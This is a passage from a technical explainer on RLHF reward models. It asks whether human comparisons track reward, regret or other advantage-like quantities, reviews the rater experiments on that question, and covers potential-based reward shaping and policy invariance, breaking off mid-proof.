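# When a reward model learns advantage instead of reward: which reward transformations preserve optimal behavior

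## What is a reward model trained on comparisons meant to learn?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The reward is a number, and someone has to supply the rule that produces it. This is easy for a board game, where the rule can be one point for a win. But nobody knows how to write a good rule for a robot that should scramble an egg or a chatbot that should give a helpful answer. The usual solution is to show people two pieces of behavior, ask which is better, and fit a function, called the reward model, to their answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

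RLHF began with simulated robots and video games and became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of the training that language models now get after their initial training on text. Instruction tuning comes before it, and developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF is still the main method for matching human preferences.

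An agent trained with a reward model learns to maximize the sum of the model's outputs over time. This treats each output as a reward, which is sound if the people who made the comparisons were judging how much reward each piece of behavior collected. But they may have been judging something else, such as how sensible the decisions were. A model fitted to those judgments measures the quality of decisions, so the sum of its outputs is not the total reward that the designers meant the agent to maximize. This difference is harmless in some cases but not in others.

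### Reward, return, value and advantage

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of start states, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

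The running example is a corridor with two cells in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Going right moves the agent from cell 1 to cell 2, and from cell 2 to the goal. Going left moves it from cell 2 back to cell 1, and going left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Every step earns a reward of −1, so the task is to reach the goal quickly. The episode ends at the goal. Formally, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is zero.

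Reward, r(s, a, s′), belongs to a single transition. The return is what the rewards of an episode add up to:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial for newcomers, gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and without discounting an infinite sum of rewards may not have a finite value. The corridor uses γ = 1.

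An agent needs to know more than the next reward, because a step that looks no worse than another may lead somewhere worse. Value functions hold that information. The state value is the expected return from a state s when the agent follows π from there on:

V_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

The action value is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have done, and follows π afterwards:

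Q_π(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)]

The advantage is the difference between the two, and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behavior in that state:

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its state-value, action-value and advantage functions are written V*, Q* and A*. Since V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a, A*(s, a) is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. Its magnitude is the expected return the agent loses by taking a instead of an optimal action, if it acts optimally afterwards.

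In the corridor, V* is the negative of the number of steps to the goal. It is −2 at cell 1, which is two steps away, and −1 at cell 2, which is one step away.

| Cell | V* | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | right | cell 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | left | cell 1 (wall) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | right | goal | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | left | cell 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

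Bumping into the wall wastes one step. Going left from cell 2 wastes two, the step left and the step back. The reward column is the same in every row, while the last column separates good moves from bad ones and ranks the bad ones.

### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) put together the procedure that most later work follows, in which three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment, and a person compares two segments of its recorded behavior, shown as video clips one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its scores to fit the accumulated choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize the sum of those scores. With 700 human comparisons,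 the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in most of the simulated robotics tasks tested.

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for inferring strengths from paired contests, connects choices to scores. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Here the contestants are segments, and each segment's rating is the sum of the scores of its steps. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the gap between two segments' ratings into the probability that one is chosen over the other. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

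Fitting the model then means choosing scores that make people's choices likely. The cross-entropy loss measures the misfit by summing −log P over all comparisons in the dataset, where P is the model's probability for the segment the person chose. A choice with a predicted probability of 95% adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one with a predicted probability of 50% adds about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of chosen segments relative to those of rejected ones.

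Language models use the same method with shorter segments. Each segment is a whole reply, treated as one action, so each sum has a single term. As *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes it, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the probability that they prefer the first is the logistic function of its score minus the second's.

The reward model is fitted to rank segments correctly, but it is then used as the reward for training a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the field "tacitly" assumes the fitted function has the same optimal policy as the true reward, and warns that the mismatch between how the function is learned and how it is used may lead to suboptimal policies.

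### Reward collected or decisions made

The Bradley–Terry formula needs some quantity to sum over a segment. In the standard reading that quantity is reward. This is the partial-return model: people tend to prefer the segment in which the agent collected more reward. For segments σ₁ and σ₂,

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σr over σ₁ − Σr over σ₂)

Christiano and colleagues told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," which encourages raters to judge each clip by the reward within it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, still call Bradley–Terry choice over summed reward a standard assumption of RLHF, though they also point to its critics.

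*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed an alternative to partial return. Its example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a looming crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return, even though the car is about to be wrecked. Partial return omits what happens after the clip ends, which most viewers would consider.

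Their alternative scores a segment by its regret, the total amount by which its decisions fell short of optimal. The regret of one step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is −A*(s, a). The regret model therefore has people prefer the segment with the larger summed A*:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(ΣA* over σ₁ − ΣA* over σ₂)

When transitions are deterministic and γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the regret of a segment becomes V*(start) − (Σr + V*(end)). Regret then depends on the partial return, Σr, and also on the optimal values of the segment's start and end states. When transitions are stochastic, defining regret by A* scores each action by its expected outcome rather than the outcome that happened to occur. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return credits the full winnings.

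In one two-step segment in the corridor, the agent starts in cell 1 and goes right twice, reaching the goal. In another, it starts in cell 2, goes left, and then bumps the wall. Both segments have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that each is chosen 50% of the time. The summed A* is 0 for the first and −2 − 1 = −3 for the second, so the regret model predicts that the first is chosen 95% of the time. The models also differ on single steps. Every move has a reward of −1, so the partial-return model scores good and bad moves the same, while the regret model scores "right" above "left" in both cells.

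Partial return reflects speed when a segment runs past the goal. An agent that steps right from cell 2 and then sits in the absorbing state collects −1 over two steps, while one that has not reached the goal collects −2. Knox and colleagues show that the partial return and regret models give the same preference probability if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. In the corridor, "right, right" from cell 1 returns −2 and "left, right, right" returns −3, so the two segments differ by 1 in both return and regret. The models can disagree when segments are cut off before the end or start in different states, and raters of robots and games usually see segments like these.

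The regret model assumes that people can recognize an optimal decision, which is doubtful when the rater is not an expert, and that they judge gambles by the odds rather than the result. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) disputes the first assumption because a rater may not know what the optimal policy is. In its model, the rater guesses how the agent on the screen would continue. A segment's score is then the discounted reward up to its last step plus the action value of that last step under the policy that produced the segment.

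This third model is similar to regret. When transitions are deterministic, a segment's score equals the value of its starting state plus the sum of the advantages along it, both under the agent's current policy. If two segments start in the same state, the starting values cancel, so the model compares summed advantages as regret does, but for the current policy instead of the optimal one. "Advantage" therefore need not mean A*, and a rater who thinks about the future at all will tend to use some value function. Experiments so far suggest that regret describes real people better than plain partial return does.

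### One formula, two readings

Set side by side, the partial-return and regret formulas differ in a single symbol. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, write both as one model with an unspecified function g of a transition:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σg over σ₁ − Σg over σ₂)

The preference model is partial return when g = r and regret when g = A*. Either way, training adjusts a network that outputs one number per step to lower the cross-entropy loss on people's choices between pairs of segments. The network therefore approximates reward if people chose by reward, and the optimal advantage if they chose by regret.

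Some researchers fit an advantage in this way on purpose. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) trains what it calls an advantage function on comparisons of robot behavior, using the logistic formula and the cross-entropy loss. Its equations would look like those of an ordinary reward model if A were replaced with r. Whether the network's output is called a reward or an advantage depends on what the designer believes about the raters.

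It is also not always possible to tell from the fitted numbers what the model has learned, because comparisons constrain only the differences between segments' sums of g. Adding a constant to g at every step doesn't change these differences when the two segments are equally long, so Christiano and colleagues could shift their scores to an average of zero. Taranovic and colleagues stress that many different ways of dividing a segment's total among its steps also fit the same choices equally well.

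In the corridor, suppose the raters choose by regret and the network fits their choices perfectly, with the free constant set so that the best action in each cell scores zero. The network outputs 0 for "right" in both cells, −1 for "left" in cell 1 and −2 for "left" in cell 2. The true reward is −1 in all four cases. A designer who assumes the raters choose by partial return treats the outputs as rewards and passes them to a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm adds them up over the episode as if each were the reward for a single step, although each is an A* value that already accounts for everything that follows the step.

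The agent may still behave optimally, because some changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. One such change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, and A* is closely related to it. But a fitted g is at best an approximation of A*. It may instead approximate the advantage of some other policy, or a mixture of reward and value that no model above describes exactly.

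Let r be the reward that expresses what people want, and let g be the reward model's output. The intended policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, while training on the reward model maximizes the expected value of g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …. If g is A*, or another value-like quantity, when does a policy that maximizes the second sum also maximize the first?

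## Do people's comparisons reflect reward, advantage or something else?

How raters choose determines what the fitted g approximates. An ordinary RLHF project cannot show how they choose, because nobody knows what reward the raters have in mind. Knox and colleagues set the reward themselves by teaching people a simple game with fixed payoffs. They then asked for comparisons and checked whether summed reward or summed A* better predicted the answers.

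### The delivery experiment

In the game, a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, one cell at a time. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the episode. Hitting a sheep loses 50 and also ends it. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van passes, but a coin can at best cancel the road penalty, so circling over one gains nothing. From every cell, the best plan ends at the destination. The designers made bad moves easy to spot and the best route hard to work out, which makes the regret model's assumption that people recognize optimal behavior somewhat less plausible.

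The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They learned the payoffs as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves on practice maps. Each rater then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short segments by choosing one of the two segments, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and everyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

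Because the payoffs were known, the researchers could compute the partial return and regret of every segment. They gave each model one free scaling factor and evaluated it with 10-fold cross-validation. The mean cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to giving the observed answer a probability of about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return. Regret therefore describes people's answers better, but it is still a weak predictor of any single answer. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because people could answer "same" and neither model allows for ties.

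In a second test, which did not depend on the overall fit, the researchers compared segment pairs with the same gap in partial return. People's preferences still correlated with the change in state value from the start to the end of each segment, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in the two groups of pairs that were large enough to test. This is strong evidence against people judging segments by partial return alone. It is weaker evidence that they judge by regret, since any rater who cares where a segment ends up would produce the same correlation.

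Knox and colleagues then treated the payoffs as unknown and learned a reward from the human choices under each model. Their regret method searches for a reward function whose implied A* explains the choices, rather than outputting A* directly. They computed an optimal policy for each learned reward and scored that policy by the true payoffs, on a scale where random play gets 0 and optimal play gets 1. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always produced policies above 0.9, and the regret model's policies usually scored a little higher. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model's policies passed 0.9 more often. The regret model also did better at every dataset size in a simulation on 100 random maps, where each model learned from choices it had generated itself.

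The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return results. Without it, the policies learned under partial return did worse than random play, although the same people had supplied the comparisons for both models.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

That failure has a theoretical explanation. Suppose raters follow a preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of segments of a given length an unlimited number of times. Knox and colleagues call that preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits the resulting data has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward.

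The regret model is provably identifiable, meaning that any reward function that fits unlimited data perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Such a function must reproduce the raters' choice probabilities, so it must rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward does. Regret is never below zero, and it equals zero only when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments with the lowest regret therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. Because an optimal policy is any policy that takes only those actions, the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The argument uses only the order of the segments, so it applies both to raters who always choose the segment with lower regret and to raters who sometimes choose the other one by mistake.

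A higher partial return doesn't guarantee better decisions, because the segment with the most reward may consist of poor ones. Knox and colleagues describe three situations in which comparisons based on partial return don't determine the optimal policy.

One example is a gamble that pays 11 or loses 10 with equal odds, next to a safe option that pays 0. Gambling is the right choice, but it would be wrong if the win paid only 9. In both cases, a rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss. Because the rankings are the same, they can't show whether to gamble, however many are collected. Inconsistent raters are more informative here, because how often they choose the win depends on how much more it is worth. A regret rater would rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option when the win pays 11, and below it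 when the win pays 9.

Another problem arises when episodes can vary in length. In the corridor, a reward of +1 per step predicts the same choices between equally long, unfinished segments as the true reward of −1, but an agent trained on it would avoid the goal for as long as it could. Under regret, the two rewards predict different choices, because +1 per step would make "right" in cell 2 a mistake. To address this problem, the second batch of delivery comparisons paired segments that ended early with segments that ran their full length. The absorbing state has zero reward by definition, so these pairs help show whether the reward for an ordinary step is positive or negative.

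The third problem arises when segments are a single step long, as when raters compare whole chatbot replies. The partial return of such a segment is a single reward, which doesn't depend on the discount factor γ. If raters choose by partial return, the designer therefore has to decide how much future rewards should count, by picking γ, without any guidance from the raters' answers. A*, by contrast, depends on γ even for a single step.

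The theorem assumes that raters choose by regret, and it applies only to a reward recovered through the regret model. It doesn't justify using the output of a network that approximates A* as the reward.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

If people only partly follow a preference model, a designer can look for a better model or try to get people to follow the one in use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to influence people in the delivery game. They tested three separate interventions, which were showing raters each segment's partial return or regret, training raters to work out that quantity, and changing only the wording of the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return wording was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret wording was "Which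 path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices in which the rater agreed with the target model by picking the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret, depending on the model.

| Intervention | Target model | Raters (steered / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
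| Displaying the quantity | regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

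The control column best shows how people choose when no one tries to influence them. In all four control groups, regret matched more choices than partial return did, by 7 points in the first and 13 to 15 in the others. This supports the earlier finding with new raters, though the research teams overlap and the evidence comes mostly from the same game.

Steering toward partial return had the larger effect because people started further away from it. Displaying the numbers and training raters in the same game each moved them toward the intended model, and all four shifts were statistically significant. Rewording the question moved raters about ten points toward partial return. It had no significant effect for regret. Agreement with regret fell by about a point, although the paper's summary of results marks a slight rise. Training for regret did not carry over to a second game, about a spaceship.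 Raters in that condition found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue from learning two games and a calculation.

The raters also scored how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained on regret gave their rule an average of 6.3, and those trained on partial return gave theirs 4.2. In the spaceship version, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. People could follow partial return when told to, but many didn't think it picked the better path.

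Each group had only nine or ten raters, who made about fifty comparisons each, so a few unusual people can shift a percentage. The significance tests also treat the choices as if each had come from a different person. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people recruited for the rewording experiment, so the results describe raters who understood the game well.

Closer agreement between raters' choices and a preference model did not always lead to a better learned reward. Raters trained on partial return made choices that agreed with it 75.5% of the time, but the rewards learned from those choices did poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Training raters on regret led to better learned rewards even in the spaceship game, where the training had not measurably changed how well regret fitted their choices.

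The wording result is probably the most practical one for anyone running an RLHF project. Telling raters to judge only what happens in the clip, as Christiano and colleagues did, may well move their answers toward partial return, but it is unlikely to make the answers depend on partial return alone. In the rewording experiment, the change in state value still tracked people's choices however the question was worded. A reward model trained on such answers would learn some mixture of reward and value.

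### Whose future does the rater imagine?

Raters who look beyond the end of a clip need some idea of what happens next. In the regret model, they expect optimal behavior. Other researchers assume that raters expect something else, and this choice changes the function that a reward model learns.

In 2024, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return, which scores a segment by adding the reward collected in it to the rater's own estimate of the return that will follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar measure, the change in expected return, which is Σr + V*(end) − V*(start). This measure assumes that raters know the environment's dynamics and judge the future as if the agent will act optimally. The bootstrapped return makes neither assumption and is meant to separate what raters want from what they may wrongly believe about the environment.

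The bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a segment gets credit for starting close to the goal. This doesn't affect the comparison if both segments start in the same state. A network that scores single steps can then fit the choices perfectly by outputting r + V̂(s′) − V̂(s), where V̂ is the rater's estimate of state value and γ = 1. This output is an advantage wherever V̂ is correct for some policy and the environment is deterministic. When the starting states differ, a network trained on one-step segments learns r + V̂(s′), an estimate of the action value. With longer segments, no sum of per-step scores can match the bootstrapped return in general, so the network can only approximate it.

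Raters' comparisons may also depend on their views about the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge an action by its advantage under the policy they expect the agent to follow. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so a rater who overestimates how well the car drives will recommend the cliff road.

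To see whether such beliefs affect real choices, they showed people pairs of driving videos from a simulator. One video in each pair showed faster driving that left little room for error, and the other showed slower, more careful driving. Both kinds of driving were legal. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the careful driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (the two groups overlap completely) to 1 (they don't overlap). Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

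The study counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and its result could have another explanation. A crash video might make viewers more wary of fast driving in general, which would change what they want rather than what they expect of this car. Dandekar and colleagues have some evidence for their interpretation. When asked which skills the car still needed, participants who had seen the crash wrote less favorably about its abilities, as rated by the language model GPT-4. But the study didn't check whether advantage under the expected policy predicts individual choices better than A* does.

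An older result points the same way. In 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues studied people who gave an agent live positive or negative feedback while it learned, and reported that the feedback on a decision depended partly on the agent's current policy. Advantage also depends on the policy, since a mediocre action is better than what a bad policy would usually do and worse than what a good one would. But giving live feedback on single actions is a different task from comparing clips, so the finding matters more to the history of the idea than as evidence about RLHF comparisons.

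In another account, a segment's score depends on the policy that produced it. Taehyun Cho and colleagues introduced this account in 2025 as policy-labeled preference learning, in which each segment is labeled with its policy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) develop it for language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They define the regret of an action as V*(s) − Q_μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that generated the behavior. The action is still compared with the best achievable value, but its own value assumes that μ is followed afterwards. Their full version also penalizes moving away from a reference policy.

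The next table shows how much these functions differ in the corridor. Its last two columns assume an agent that goes left or right at random. The agent's expected return is −6 from cell 1 and −4 from cell 2. The bootstrapped column assumes a rater who correctly estimates future return under optimal play.

| Cell and move | Partial return: r | Regret: A* | Bootstrapped return: r + V*(s′) | Advantage, random agent expected | Q_μ − V*, random agent shown |
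|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | −1 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| 1, left | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| 2, right | −1 | 0 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| 2, left | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −6 |

Every column except the first scores "right" above "left" in both cells, so a reward model trained on any of those columns would work for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. The columns differ when scores from different cells are compared or added. A* is the same for "right" in both cells, but the other three value-based columns score it higher in cell 2. The advantage of a random agent is positive for good moves, whereas A* is never positive.

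In the last column, "Right" in cell 1 scores −3 when a random agent does it and 0 when an optimal agent does it, because the random agent is likely to waste steps later. A reward model that takes only the state and action as input cannot represent both numbers. If the comparisons mix behavior from several policies, the model will learn a blend of their regrets that doesn't match any one policy's regret. Cho and colleagues attach the policy label to avoid this.

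Kim and colleagues justify their account with psychological research, which finds that people simulate likely futures and compare outcomes with what might have happened. Their own experiments measure how well language models perform after training on generated preference data, with many of the pairs labeled by whether a math solution was correct. Good results in these experiments are a reason to use the method, but they are not evidence about how human raters choose.

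### Can raters recognize an optimal decision?

The regret model requires the most of raters. In *SP3O*, Assmus and colleagues doubt that raters know the optimal policy. They also object that estimating A* requires understanding all the dynamics of the environment, which is implausible when the environment is complicated. Their own model relies on a prediction by raters, but watching the clip gives raters at least some basis for it.

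They also allow the prediction to be wrong by a limited amount. The prediction's weight in the score shrinks by a factor of γ with each additional step in the segment, so the score for a longer clip depends less on the rater's prediction. This decrease is slow when γ = 0.99, where the prediction still has about 61% of its full weight after a fifty-step clip.

A defender of regret can answer that people behaved more like regret raters than partial-return raters, even on a map designed to hide the best route. They did so without instruction and apparently without effort, though explicit calculation tired them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people may approximate regret by intuition, much as a casual chess player can see that a move is bad without knowing the best one. The identifiability proof doesn't require exact values either, as long as raters usually favor the segment with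 less regret. The *SP3O* model is also demanding, since a rater must infer an agent's future behavior from a short clip. Assmus and colleagues tested their method on simulated preferences, so they have no evidence that people do this.

These replies work for the delivery game but don't extend much further. All of its raters had learned the rules and payoffs, practiced driving the van, and passed a comprehension test, so the experiments nearly ensured that the regret model's assumption would hold. But someone comparing two ways for an unfamiliar robot to walk, or two halves of a long technical argument, may not be able to tell an optimal step from a merely plausible one.

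The delivery data also cannot show whether people judge a gamble by its odds or by its result, because the game is deterministic, which makes regret and the change in expected return the same quantity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran one experiment that involved chance, with ten raters per condition, by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favor the change in expected return, but it moved the answers significantly toward regret. The question about better decision-making had no significant effect.

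It may also be a mistake to want raters who assume optimal play. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters judging an agent that sometimes moved at random in a small grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were random, raters who expected a perfect agent produced a policy with an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for raters who expected the true amount of randomness. The first group's preferences led the agent too close to the cliffs. When only a tenth of the moves were random, however, raters who expected a perfect agent produced the better average return, 3.11 against 1.47.

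None of these human studies fitted regret, bootstrapped return and belief-based advantage to the same set of choices, so we don't yet know which of them best explains people's comparisons. The evidence that raters look past the end of the clip is much stronger. A reward model trained on their answers will learn whatever they expect to happen after the clip, and it may give positive scores to good moves where A* would be zero.

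## Which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged?

A reward model fitted to people's comparisons probably outputs some mixture of reward and value. Whether an agent trained on that output still behaves optimally depends on how the output differs from the true reward. Some differences never change which policy is best, regardless of their size, but others can lead the agent to a very bad policy even when they are small.

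The theory of which reward changes preserve the optimal policy grew out of a problem with reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent that learns slowly. The added rewards sometimes changed what the agent learned to do. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. In their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, collecting rewards on the half of each circle that led toward the goal and losing nothing on the way back. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, since touching the ball repeatedly may yield more reward than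 scoring.

The same failure occurs in the corridor if every move to the right gets a bonus of 3. Each move right then earns 2, while each move left still earns −1. Walking from cell 1 to the goal earns 4 in total. Stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 and back earns only 1, but the agent can repeat that loop forever, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

### Shaping terms that cancel

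The remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and adds the following term to the reward for each transition:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let Φ be −6 in cell 1, −3 in cell 2 and 0 at the goal. Each move to the right adds 3 and bumping the wall adds nothing, as with the failed bonus. The only change is that moving left from cell 2 subtracts 3. A loop between the two cells therefore earns 2 going right and −4 going left, for a total of −2, the same as under the true reward.

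To prove that this works for any Φ, add up the shaping terms along an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with each term discounted like any other reward:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens between every pair of neighboring brackets. This is called telescoping. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

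γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state where Φ is zero, the first term disappears. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to nothing as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases,

return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence s₀, so shaping changes every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount, and the optimal policy stays the same. The equation holds for each episode, so this is true in both deterministic and stochastic environments.

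The same argument applies from any state onward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the consequences for every policy π, optimal or not:

V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s)

Q′_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − Φ(s)

A′_π(s, a) = A_π(s, a)

The advantage doesn't change, because the shifts in Q and V cancel. Shaping also preserves the ranking of all policies, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the original one. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, the ranking stays the same even when the potential Φ is wrong, and the designer can keep revising Φ during training.

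With discounting, every step of a loop can earn a positive shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points this out to correct an explanation sometimes given for the theorem, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is −10 in every state except the terminal one, where it is 0. Each ordinary step then earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and the step that ends the episode earns 10. The discounted total is 10 whether the agent finishes at once, takes an extra step first (1 + 0.9 × 10), or wanders forever (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), so looping earns no more shaping reward than finishing does.

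The theorem covers which policies are optimal but not how soon an algorithm finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from useful states. Shaping matters mainly at the start of learning, for a reason given in Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several common algorithms, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial Q estimates include Φ, so shaping is equivalent to an initial guess that experience will correct if it is bad.

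Practical training methods may also depart from the sum used in the proof. *TACO* (2026), a method for training AI agents to use tools, adds a signal of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but then normalizes scores across a group of attempts. *TACO* therefore cites the theorem as a reason for the design, without claiming that the whole procedure preserves the optimal policy.

### The potential at the end of an episode

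The term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent's actions influence both. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a terminal state and earns 0, while another leads to a different terminal state and earns 100. If the potentials of these states are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, leaving out the −Φ(s) that both share. Shaping therefore makes the worse action optimal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

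Dropping the shaping term on the final step doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends one state earlier, and the potentials of the states just before the two endings can differ just as much. Grześ solves it by setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, which cancels all the shaping reward the agent has accumulated.

The optimal policy can also change when there is only one goal. When γ is below 1, the potential at the goal is discounted more the later the agent arrives, so a positive potential favors arriving sooner and a negative one favors delay. The leftover term is the same for every policy only when γ = 1 and every policy reaches the same goal.

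Time limits also count as endings. Grześ recommends treating the state where a time limit interrupts an episode as terminal for that episode, with a potential of zero, and using its ordinary potential otherwise. Ignoring this causes little error if the limit is distant. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies navigation with a limit of 324 steps and bounds the leftover term by γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, which is about 4% of that potential at the paper's discount factor of 0.99.

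### Why no other added term is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added term that doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some task in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. The term may do no harm in other tasks, but a designer can't rule out the harm without knowing more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced the bicycle and similar "bugs" to shaping rewards without the potential-based form.

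A short argument shows where the form comes from. Suppose that adding F is safe whatever the original reward is, and take an original reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for that reward, so every policy must still be optimal after the designer adds F. This is possible only if F gives all policies the same return from any given state. Call this shared return −Φ(s). It equals F on the first step plus γ times the shared return from the next state:

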